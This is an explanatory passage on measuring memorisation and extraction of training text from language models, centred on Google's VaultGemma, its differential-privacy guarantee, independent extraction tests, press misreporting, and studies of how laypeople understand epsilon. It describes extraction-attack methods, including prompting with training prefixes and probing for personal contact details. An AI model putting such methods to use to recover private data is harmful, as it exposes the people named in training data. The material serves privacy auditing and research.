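Suppose a developer tests n texts drawn at random and extracts none of them. If the true extraction rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n (−ln 0.05 is 2.996). The developer can state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. This limit is 1% after 300 texts, 0.03% after 10,000, and 3 in a million after a million. By the same calculation, Cooper and colleagues find that a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an output whose probability is 1%.

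This limit applies only to the kind of text the developer sampled and the way it was tested. Finding no memorisation in 10,000 random web pages puts no limit on the rate for medical records, for longer prompts, or for near-copies if the test counted only exact copies. The texts also have to be independent. Ten thousand passages from 50 books provide much less information than ten thousand passages from different books, because a model that has memorised one page of a book has often memorised others.

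A very low rate can still amount to many passages. If the training data contains ten billion passages, 3 in a million is 30,000 of them.

If n attempts to extract a single text all fail, the same arithmetic puts the chance of extracting that one text at no more than about 3/n per attempt, with that prompt and those settings. Readers need to know whether n counts texts or attempts.

### Comparing with texts the model never saw

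When a test finds matches, the model may have produced some of them just by predicting well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, from July 2026, turns the matched comparison into a formal test for this. Cooper and colleagues begin with a deliberately absurd case, in which they gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B passages from Wikipedia and asked it to repeat them. It exactly reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written after that data ended, so the first figure is not evidence of memorisation.

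The test itself goes as follows:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the model, the prompts, the settings and the score. The score is usually the probability that the model produces the passage's ending.
2. Collect control texts that the model cannot have seen, but that match the tested texts in source, format and length. The researchers tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated 2021 to 2023, and used 5,000 from entries dated 2024 as controls.
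3. Choose a false-positive rate, which is how often the test may wrongly call an unseen text memorised.
4. Score the controls and rank them. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fifth-highest score becomes the threshold.
5. Score the tested texts in exactly the same way, and claim memorisation only for those that score above the threshold.
6. To estimate a memorisation rate, subtract the false-positive rate from the share of tested texts above the threshold.

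The threshold in step 4 works because another unseen text of the same kind, ranked with the 5,000 controls, is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 5,001, or about 0.1%. A score above the fifth-highest control is therefore hard to explain by the text's predictability alone.

The length of the ending greatly affected the results. In the usual yes-or-no test, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token endings from its training data, against a baseline of 1.84% for unseen ones. A tester without controls would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation, even though the model reproduced unseen endings about 24% as often as seen ones. For 50-token endings, the baseline was much lower, at 0.04%, but it rests on a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

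Short endings did even worse when the researchers scored endings by their probability. To keep false positives at 0.1%, they needed a probability threshold of 0.95 for 10-token endings but only about 9 in a million for 50-token endings. After they subtracted the false positives, the memorisation rate was 1.06% for the short endings and 2.64% for the long ones, whereas in the customary test the short endings had given a rate ten times higher than the long ones.

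The result depends on the quality of the controls. New texts often quote old ones, and the researchers found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest threshold, removing them raised the memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls make the test understate memorisation, which is the safer error for someone accusing a developer of memorisation but not for a developer reporting on itself. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested texts, the threshold is too low, and ordinary predictable text looks memorised. Sometimes no good match exists. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so someone testing for memorisation of his Sherlock Holmes stories would have to use recent mysteries by other writers as controls and report that choice.

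The test limits how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a memorised text. The model may therefore still hold a text that scores below the threshold, and may produce it after a different prompt or with different settings. A developer can conclude from the 2.64% figure that the model has memorised at least about that share of the passages, but cannot tell whether it has memorised any of the other 97%.

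### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues used a different method for books, because a single book is not a random sample. They paired *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a novel that Dan Brown published after the model's cutoff, and scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both. They removed any quotations from older works from the newer book, then used its highest remaining score as the threshold. They did the same for three other pairs of books by the same author. Since each threshold comes from one control book, this method does not give a false-positive rate.

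The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ counts as evidence of memorisation here, because the model assigned no passage in the newer book a higher probability. By this measure, it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and practically none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*, so an average over the four would not describe any of them well.

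Nobody could extract a text with a probability that low. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With an illustrative limit of 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* is 12.3%, or 18.7% if near-copies count.

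A developer could truthfully publish either 12.3% or 68.5%. The lower figure suits readers who want to know how much of the book a determined person could extract, and the higher one suits those who want to know how much of it the model holds. Publishing the 12.3% as "the share memorised" would be wrong.

### A figure for the cost of extraction

Liu and colleagues argue that neither a low ε nor weak membership inference rules out extraction, and they propose measuring directly how many queries extraction takes. A model satisfies their "(l, b)-inextractability" for a chosen set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any stretch of l tokens from the set. The form comes from cryptography, where specialists rate a cipher's strength in bits. Each extra unit of b doubles the number of queries. At b = 0 the first query can be enough, while b = 10 means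 about a thousand queries, b = 20 about a million and b = 30 about a billion.

Because 2^b is an average, an attacker may succeed much sooner. At b = 20, the formula for repeated attempts gives about a 9% chance of success within 100,000 queries.

To estimate b, the tester runs the model over each protected text and records the rank the model gives the true next token at every position. A token in rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, whatever randomness settings the user chooses, because r − 1 other tokens are at least as probable. Multiplying these limits over a stretch of l tokens gives a ceiling on the chance of producing the stretch in one attempt. If the true token ranks first at 30 positions in a 50-token stretch and second at the other 20, the ceiling is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, so b = 20. The figure for the whole set is the lowest b of any stretch in it.

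The multiplication is rigorous, but the ranks come from a test. The tester prompts the model with the text that precedes the stretch, and the true tokens might rank higher with a different prompt. Liu and colleagues found that prompts which took hundreds of times more queries to construct barely outperformed the original text. That result comes from 200 extractions on a small fine-tuned model, and better prompts may exist for other models. When the true token ranks below the few candidates that the service reveals to users, their procedure also uses the model's ordinary probability instead of 1/r, so the result is no longer a strict ceiling. The estimate covers only the listed texts. Unlike ε, a published b is therefore a measured figure, even though its definition refers to any attacker.

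The protection also shrinks if the attacker would accept any one of many texts. With M protected stretches, b can fall by as much as log₂ M. For a million stretches, that is a loss of up to about 20, which would cancel a b of 20.

If a model reproduces even one stretch of text in the customary test, b falls to 0 for the whole collection. For large collections, it is therefore more informative to report the share of stretches that can be extracted in fewer than a chosen number of queries. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments on a collection of books, two kinds of additional training together reduced the share extractable in fewer than about four billion queries (b = 32) from 20% to 0.4%. Predictable text also takes few queries to extract, so a low number does not prove memorisation without a matched comparison.

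### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

Most users never type the opening of a training document. A test that does so measures what the model *can* leak, and its result may be far from what users see. Barmina and colleagues measured both for the same models, using two models with 7 billion parameters and OLMo 3 32B. They removed any ordinary sentence that appeared in the training data, so that it could not act as a disguised extraction prompt, and then looked for copied runs of at least 50 tokens:

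| Input | Share of outputs with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Unseen sentences that resemble the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Prompting with ordinary sentences led to much less copying than prompting with training text. But with no prompt, OLMo 3 copied a long run in 41.4% of its outputs, compared with 9.0% when the researchers prompted it with training text. Much of the unprompted copying was boilerplate such as licences and code, and 72 of the 100 OLMo 3 matches that the researchers inspected were coding exercises or code. Repetition in the training data does not explain all of the copying, since one of the smaller models copied runs that occur there only once. It did so in 6.6% of unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% when prompted with training text.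 These higher unprompted rates are another reason not to call the customary extraction rate an upper bound.

Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison in a propensity score, which is the rate for the non-adversarial input divided by the sum of that rate and the rate for training text. A score of 0.5 means that both lead to equal copying. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. The score doesn't show how high the rates are, since two rates of 10% give the same 0.5 as two rates of 0.01%. The researchers always report the rates next to it.

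These models had no chat training, which could change the results in either direction, and the inputs were not a sample of real requests. Real users also make requests that fall in between, such as naming a book and its author without quoting it. Barmina and colleagues warn that their method is not a compliance tool and that a low score is not evidence that a given document is safe. Unlike an extraction test, the method can still support a statement about how often people would receive training text without looking for it.

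### What each kind of figure supports

| Figure | What it supports | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate from one output per text | The share of sampled texts that the model reproduced in this test | Misses near-copies and texts that appear only sometimes, and includes predictable text |
| Extraction rate over n attempts | The share of texts with a stated chance of appearing within n attempts | Rises with n and changes with the settings, so rates from different tests are not comparable |
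| No extraction from n random texts | A rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, for texts sampled and tested the same way | Readers take it to mean that the model memorised nothing |
| Rate from a matched comparison | The model memorised at least about this share | Depends on the controls, and readers may assume that the model did not memorise the rest |
| Share that is memorised and extractable within a query budget | How much a determined person could get out with that many attempts | The budget is a judgement, and the model may hold far more |
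| Cost of extraction, (l, b) | An estimate of the average number of queries needed for the most exposed protected text | Looks like a proof, and falls if any of many texts will do |
| Copying rate for ordinary inputs | How often inputs of this kind lead to long copied passages | Other inputs can lead to much more copying, and no particular document is shown to be safe |

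## VaultGemma: one guarantee, its tests and its retelling

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the first step. The proof, two sets of extraction tests and several public explanations all concern this model, so a reader can follow one claim from the mathematics to the trade press.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. That length was an engineering decision, which also fixed how much text one unit of the guarantee covers. According to *VaultGemma*, shorter sequences need less computing power, which left room for the very large batches that private training requires.

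### A document that enters seven times

Google built the training data by drawing documents from many sources, weighted by quality. A single document could enter up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

Under the repetition rule, which multiplies ε by the number of copies, a text that entered seven times has an effective ε of 14. The largest ratio is then e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4. The allowance δ grows too. Removing the copies one at a time adds a δ at every step, and each further step multiplies what has built up by e^ε. The total is δ × (1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e¹²), about 190,000 times the published figure. For one guess at a random nine-digit account number, this gives:

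| Copies | Largest ratio | δ | Ceiling on a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56 in a billion |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 in 1,000 |

These ceilings hold for every procedure with this ε and δ, so the real exposure may be far lower. A calculation from the full description of the noise might give a smaller number, as it did for the 2020 Census. Noise can also keep a model from learning text that appears very often. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The dataset was tiny, though, and VaultGemma's batches of about half a million sequences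 probably make repeated text easier to learn.

Seven is also only the number of times Google drew one document. If 50 websites carry the same press release, they count as 50 documents, and the formal ceiling is useless for a text with that many copies. However, ε ≤ 2.0 does cover every use of the same sequence during training. Each sequence entered a batch about four times on average over 100,000 steps.

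The usual rule is that δ should be no larger than one divided by the number of training sequences. Google's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, which gives a limit of 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹, and the published δ is slightly above it. This probably matters little, because the noise used in training doesn't cause the catastrophic failures that the rule guards against, but a regulator working through a checklist would still be right to ask about it.

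### A million samples and no match

Google ran the usual 50-token test on roughly a million samples from across the training data's sources and found no exact or near copies. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such copies is at most about 3 in a million for text sampled and tested in the same way.

A developer can get close to zero on this test without differential privacy. Google's Gemma 3 1B has no privacy guarantee, yet it reproduced only 0.0005% of the samples, or about 5 in a million. That figure comes from *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which also gives rates of about 1% for the first Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 0.04% for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B is the better comparison for judging the effect of differential privacy, because Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data and with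 the older Gemma 2 recipe. VaultGemma reproduced fewer than 3 samples in a million, compared with about 400 for Gemma 2 2B. Some of that difference may be due to size, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large and larger models memorise more.

In *VaultGemma*, Google calls the rate "a model's likelihood of producing near-copies of text used in training", which readers could easily mistake for a user's chance of seeing copied text.

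### An independent test on frequent text

Random samples contain little of the text that models memorise most readily. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for that text, starting with a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training data. Each passage is 100 tokens long and appears at least five times in the Pile, where its first half has only one continuation. The benchmark leaves out passages whose continuation repeats itself or already appears in the prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's vocabulary, 14,460 passages remained.

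| Model | Exact copy | Copy within 10% | Exact copy in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages exactly, roughly 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. Some of that difference may come from VaultGemma's smaller size. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size, but Meta trained it on different data. Five attempts with some randomness raised the rate by a similar proportion for VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, so private training gave no extra protection against a persistent user. When the testers asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the continuations.

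The 7.6% is not strictly a memorisation rate. Diwan and colleagues did not run a matched comparison with unseen text, so some of the matches may be passages that any competent model would complete. They also had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm that it contains these passages.

One of their examples is hard to explain by predictability. VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the model must have learned the hash from somewhere. If the hash had appeared in only seven training sequences, the guarantee would limit the chance of producing it to about 2 in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from δ. The hash therefore probably appeared in more than seven, as well-known hashes do in public code.

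None of this shows that the guarantee failed, and Diwan and colleagues agree that it never covered these attacks. Che and colleagues work out when an extraction test can refute a claimed ε. For success rates like these, and ignoring δ, the baseline probability has to be lower than the success rate divided by e^ε. If each passage filled a single training sequence, a 7.6% success rate would contradict ε = 2 only if the baseline was below about 1%. With five copies, the effective ε is 10, and the baseline would have to be below about 3 in a million. Nobody outside Google knows the number of copies, and nobody measured the baseline, so the result can't contradict the proof.

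The two tests are harder to reconcile with each other. If VaultGemma reproduces 12.7% of frequent passages at least approximately, but fewer than 3 in a million of all samples, then such passages can make up at most about 24 in a million of Google's samples. That is possible, and differential privacy should suppress rare text much more than common text. But it would mean that nearly everything Gemma 2 2B reproduced in Google's test was less common than the benchmark passages. *VaultGemma* describes the samples too briefly for an outsider to check this.

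Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone with a common first name. Two outputs contained details that a web search matched to real people. In one, VaultGemma gave the full name and employer of a council worker. The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. There were only two cases, the details were public, and there was no comparison with another model. The guarantee allows this when a person's details appear on many pages, which may be little comfort to that person.

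### The cost in performance

Google compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which it calls VaultGemma's non-private counterpart, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The table's first four rows come from Google's results. For the last two, Ramesh and colleagues asked each model to write encyclopedia articles on given topics, then used another language model to split the articles into single claims and check them against Wikipedia.

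| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

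Google says private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 on science articles, which is especially sobering because the Wikipedia articles behind those results date from after 2020. VaultGemma had probably trained on them, and GPT-2 could not have.

The noise that protects privacy also causes the loss of knowledge. It hides both a phone number and a fact about a rare disease if each occurs only once, because the training procedure cannot distinguish them. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models often fill such gaps with false statements, which they trace to the model spreading its probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. Anyone who tells users that a model "does not know" rare private facts should therefore expect it to invent some.

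### From the proof to the press

Google explained the guarantee in a blog post, on a product page and on a model card, the standard description that accompanies a published model, and several technology sites then retold it. SiliconANGLE's *Google's VaultGemma sets new standards for privacy-preserving AI performance* (2025) and Techzine's *Google launches VaultGemma* both reported privacy without a loss of performance. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* reported the five-year gap correctly. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* described the guarantee as protecting individual people.

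| Wording | Where | Does the guarantee support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "limiting the extent to which the model's outputs can reveal information" about one training example | Google's model card | Yes, provided readers learn that an example is a 1,024-token sequence |
| "essentially does not know that fact" | *VaultGemma* blog post | Only for a fact that is hard to guess and occurs in one sequence |
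| "guaranteed not to remember such facts" | *Masking Private Data in Training Sets* | Nearly, for a phone number that occurs once: the chance is tiny, but not zero |
| "those documents could not be reconstructed later" | The Decoder | Only in part, since long or repeated documents fill several units |
| "prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples" | *VaultGemma* product page | No, it limits the effect of each sequence and does not reduce it to nothing |
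| "limits how much information about any one person can be learned" | Help Net Security | No, because one person's data can fill many sequences |
| "cannot remember or leak sensitive data" | SiliconANGLE and Techzine | No |
| "Helps ensure privacy compliance" | *VaultGemma* product page | No, ε does not establish that any legal duty has been met |

The blog post contains the best plain-language account of the eight. It says that if information about a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", because its answers will be "statistically similar" to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. It adds that if many sequences contain the information, the model will generally be able to provide it. Without using a formula, the explanation identifies the privacy unit, compares two situations and includes the main exception.

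The explanation still has two weaknesses. First, "statistically similar" can mean a difference of up to a factor of 7.4, which is harmless for a nine-digit number but not for a yes-or-no fact about someone's health, as the example of Jessie's cancer record showed. Second, the post leaves out the cases between "a single sequence" and "many". A reader whose details appear on three web pages can't tell which sentence applies to them, and the formal limit for three copies is a factor of 403. Elsewhere in the post, Google says that a guarantee for each user would be better where developers know which data came from whom. That remark would have helped readers more next to the explanation.

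The model card's opening description is accurate, but its ethics section overstates the guarantee. There, Google writes that differential privacy will "ensure the model's parameters do not memorize individual training examples". Google also says that the zero in the extraction test "strongly validates" the training method. The test doesn't support so strong a claim, given that Gemma 3 1B came within a few texts per million of the same result.

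The most consequential phrase on the product page may be the promise of "custom models that are private by design". A company could reasonably take this to mean that a model it fine-tunes on customer records will inherit the protection. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without added noise, it reproduced 6.3% of the contact details that appeared 20 times in the new data, compared with 7.7% for Gemma 3 1B, which was pretrained without differential privacy. The promise holds only if the company also fine-tunes with differential privacy.

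Most of the press coverage dropped the qualifications about repeated text and described memorisation as impossible rather than limited. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets* is an exception, giving the example of a celebrity's leaked address, which a model can learn if several publications print it. But its headline describes the model as "redacting personal information", though the noise treats all text alike and redacts nothing. ITdaily's *LLM that Stays Silent when Necessary* has a headline in which VaultGemma "Intentionally Forgets Sensitive Data". Both headlines suggest that the model recognises secrets and withholds them, and a user who believes this might trust it with text that no guarantee covers.

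Some errors have no basis in Google's publications. SiliconANGLE wrote that the model enables differential privacy "without any performance hit", and Techzine wrote that it performs comparably to non-private Gemma models of the same size. In Google's table, VaultGemma scores 22 percentage points below its non-private counterpart on HellaSwag and 29 below on TriviaQA. Both articles also cite results on MMLU and Big-Bench, neither of which is among the seven benchmarks in Google's report. Help Net Security added that external reviewers had verified the guarantee and that Google used open datasets and synthetic data. Google's report mentions no external review, and describes the data as web documents, code and science articles. The claim of outside verification would particularly reassure readers, who would have no reason to doubt it.

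### Newer private models

As of late 2026, no developer appears to have released an open language model with private pretraining since VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues, in September, and Noor and colleagues, in November, both still used it as their example of such a model. Google's public work has moved towards fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk by a member of the VaultGemma team, described the software library behind the model as "proving that Differential Privacy (DP) works at production scale". VaultGemma does show that the method runs on 2,048 chips and trillions of tokens. Whether it works well enough for a customer depends on the results in the performance table above.

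The talk's stated aim is to protect specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction attacks. This promise is narrower than the one on the product page. It is also easier to check, because the company doing the fine-tuning knows what the dataset contains and often which customer each record belongs to, so it can remove duplicates and choose the person as the privacy unit.

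## What laypeople understood when epsilon was explained to them

Researchers have tested explanations of differential privacy on several thousand members of the public, but most of those explanations leave out ε. They describe the method or give a general assurance of protection, so a reader can't tell an ε of 0.1 from an ε of 10. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative experiment on explaining ε itself, with 963 US adults.

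### An employee, a manager and a noisy count

Respondents imagined that their company was asking everyone on their team whether they felt adequately supported by their manager. In the scenario, respondents wanted to answer "no", but the manager might retaliate with a bad review or extra work. The company would add random noise to the number of "no" answers and send the manager only the result. This is a worst case because the manager already knows that everyone else will answer "yes", so the true count is 1 if the respondent answers "no" and 0 otherwise.

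To turn ε into frequencies, the researchers worked out how the manager would guess. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the true count and spreads out as ε gets smaller. The manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee answered "no", and guesses "no" whenever the reported count is above 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1. The manager guesses "no" with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) if the employee did answer "no", and with probability ½e^(−ε/2) if the employee stayed out or answered "yes".

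At ε = 0.5 these probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39. Respondents therefore read that if they took part, 61 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered "no", compared with 39 out of 100 if they did not take part.

| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if the employee stays out | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if the employee answers "no" | Most correct guesses out of 100 that this ε allows |
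|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98 |

Respondents saw only the two middle columns. The last column, calculated as in the example of Jessie's cancer record, gives the limit for any kind of noise when the guesser starts at 50%, so another procedure with the same ε could expose the employee more than the frequencies in the middle columns suggest. Those frequencies also depend on the manager's initial suspicion. Nanayakkara and colleagues give an adjustment in an appendix, under which a suspicion of 60% changes 39 and 61 to 48 and 68. If the suspicion were above about 62%, the manager would believe the employee had answered "no" whatever the report contained.

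Each respondent saw one value of ε in one of three formats. The first gave the two frequencies in a sentence each. The second added an icon array, a grid of small symbols that each stood for a possible report, with those that pointed to a "no" in colour. The third replaced the odds with ten sample reports, five that the manager might receive if the employee took part and five if the employee did not. For some respondents the company's survey was optional, while others had to answer but could lie.

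There were also two control groups. One read the scenario without any privacy protection. The other read a description of differential privacy that doesn't mention ε, adapted from *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

### Who answered correctly

Two true-or-false statements tested objective comprehension, meaning whether people understood the risk rather than whether they felt they did. The first was that the manager is more likely to think "no" if the employee answers "no", which is true at every ε in the experiment. The second replaced "more likely" with "more than twice as likely", which is true at ε = 2 and 4 but false at 0.1 and 0.5. "I don't know" counted as wrong.

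Respondents who saw the icon array scored higher than the control group, which had no protection (odds ratio 2.36, 95% confidence interval 1.38 to 4.05). Those who saw sample reports scored lower (odds ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.54). If half of the control group had answered both questions correctly, these odds ratios would correspond to about 70% of the icon-array group and 24% of the sample-report group doing so.

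The icon-array group did better than the control group, even though the control group had no probability to interpret. The control group had to work out from the story that the manager would find out without protection, while the icon-array group had two numbers in front of them to compare. The result is good evidence that people can read and compare two frequencies, but weaker evidence that they understood the privacy method.

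The experiment also leaves it uncertain whether text with an icon array works better than text alone. Compared with sample reports, the odds ratio was 4.68 for text alone and 7.56 for text with the icon array, but the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers report no direct test between the two. Text alone did not differ significantly from the no-protection control.

Nanayakkara and colleagues say in their abstract that odds-based explanations are more effective than existing ones that gloss over ε. They couldn't test this for objective comprehension, because the two statements used to measure it have no definite right answer without ε, so the group that read the existing description never saw them. The advantage over the existing description was in whether people felt they had enough information to decide, with odds ratios of 1.76 for the text and 1.66 for the icon array.

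Sample reports probably failed because ten numbers are too few to reveal the pattern. At ε = 0.5, the noise moves the count by 2 on average, while the employee's answer moves it by 1. By a rough calculation, the five reports without the employee's answer will average higher than the five with it about 3 times in 10, which would suggest that taking part *lowers* the manager's suspicion. At ε = 0.1, this happens nearly 5 times in 10. Everyone with the same ε saw the same ten draws, so an unlucky set would have misled them all. The reports could also contain fractions and negative counts, which respondents had to accept as a side effect of the method. One respondent asked for "the chances that my [manager] gets a higher number", which the other two formats provided.

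Participants with higher numeracy were more likely to understand the explanations (odds ratio 2.23), as were those who were very worried about the manager's reaction. Earlier medical research had suggested that icon arrays help people who struggle with numbers. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not report the effect of numeracy for each format, so their results don't show whether the icon array narrowed the gap between more and less numerate participants.

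### Feeling informed and agreeing to share

None of the three formats made people feel they understood the protection better than the existing description did, and none made them more confident in their decision than either control did. Felt understanding also varied with things that have little to do with the explanation. Men reported more of it than other respondents, and people with the highest level of education reported less.

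People were less willing to share their data when ε was higher, which means weaker privacy. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81, so moving from 0.1 to 4 cut them by more than half. Sample reports, the format people understood worst, persuaded the most people to share. Compared with the existing description, the odds of sharing were nearly four times as high with sample reports, a little over twice as high with odds in text, and nearly twice as high with the icon array.

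The researchers suggest that differences in how able people felt to decide may explain this. Another possibility is that a set of widely varying reports makes the noise look stronger than it is, which would falsely reassure people. Either way, a developer who chose the explanation that got the most users to agree to share would have picked the worst of the three.

Some respondents to the compulsory survey cared little about the odds. Several refused to lie whatever the risk, and others wanted their complaint to count because it might improve conditions for colleagues. For these respondents, noise has a drawback as well as a benefit, but the explanations covered only the benefit. Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth (2024) addressed this problem in *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, using interfaces for people deciding whether to donate data.

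### A number that made no difference

A similar but earlier experiment had a much more discouraging result. In *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022) asked 343 US crowd workers to imagine that a ride-sharing app was passing their location data to a local authority. Each saw one of seven notifications. Six gave the risk from sharing the data, either as a percentage (52%) or as a frequency (26 out of 50). Some of these also gave the risk without sharing (50% or 25 out of 50), and others added the chance that nothing would be revealed. The seventh used a description from Xiong and colleagues that contained no number.

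Participants then judged four true-or-false statements. They averaged 1.74 correct answers, below the 2 expected from guessing. The averages for the seven notifications ranged from 1.58 to 1.98 and did not differ significantly. Participants felt they understood the notification without a number best, rating their understanding at 5.6 on a 7-point scale. The only notification rated significantly lower, at 4.58, paired the frequency with the no-sharing risk, and it had the highest comprehension score. Franzen and colleagues reasonably describe the high rating for the notification without a number as overconfidence.

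Three differences in design probably explain why numbers helped in one experiment and not in the other:

- Franzen and colleagues used only ε = 0.1. At that value, the risk with sharing is 52% and the risk without it is 50%, so there was hardly any difference for participants to notice.
- Their questions were about general properties of differential privacy, such as whether some risk exists even without sharing. As they acknowledge, they did not measure whether people understood the level of protection, which is the thing the number expresses.
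- Some of their notifications gave a single number. Nanayakkara and colleagues always gave two, one for each choice open to the respondent.

The single number can also make a strong guarantee sound weak. Participants read that "at most" 52% of statistics would reveal whether they had visited a location. This is a very strong guarantee, because the 52% is the success rate of someone guessing yes or no, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without that comparison, the system sounds as if it leaks more often than not, and a reader will tend to treat the whole 52% as harm done by sharing.

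Franzen and colleagues also could not recommend frequencies over percentages, or the reverse. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that people reason better with frequencies, but Franzen and colleagues found no such difference, and Nanayakkara and colleagues used only frequencies in their own experiment. The case for "61 out of 100" over "61%" therefore rests mostly on research into medical risks. That research also supports using one denominator throughout, because people can mistake 1 out of 10 for a smaller risk than 10 out of 100.

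*To share or not to share* (2023) comes closest to the subject of language models, because its participants judged the risk of giving sensitive data to language-processing systems with differential privacy. It turns ε into statements such as "In 1 out of 100 cases data misuse can occur", and each participant judged 225 such situations. The risk figure depends on the number of people in the dataset as well as on ε, so the same ε can produce quite different "x out of 100" statements, depending on which attack the researcher assumes. Franzen and colleagues would also advise against the "1 in x" format, because medical studies have found that it distorts how large a risk seems.

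Franzen and colleagues found no significant effect of numeracy on correct answers. Numeracy significantly affected how well people felt they understood only one notification, the percentage with the no-sharing risk. In their abstract, they report more broadly that several notifications disadvantaged people with low numeracy, who seemed overconfident. Nanayakkara and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear effect of numeracy. The difference may be because nearly everyone in the study by Franzen and colleagues scored at the level of guessing, which would make an effect of numeracy hard to detect.

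### Definitions and consequences

Much of the research that leaves out ε concerns the more basic question of who can see the raw data. In central differential privacy, an organisation collects everyone's true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never holds the true answers. Someone who steals the database therefore gets real records under the central model but only noisy ones under the local model.

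Xiong and colleagues ran a series of experiments on explaining this, set in a health app that asks for personal details. In the last one, 540 people answered questions with the description still available to reread. Some descriptions gave a definition, and others stated a consequence, for instance that "your personal information may be leaked if the company's database is compromised". A third kind followed the data from the user to the company and on to outsiders. For central differential privacy, the shares of correct answers were:

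| Question about | Definition | Consequence | Path of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could learn | 19.3% | 87.2% | 51.1% |
| What the company's employees could learn | 28.4% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| What other companies could learn | 52.3% | 52.3% | 59.3% |
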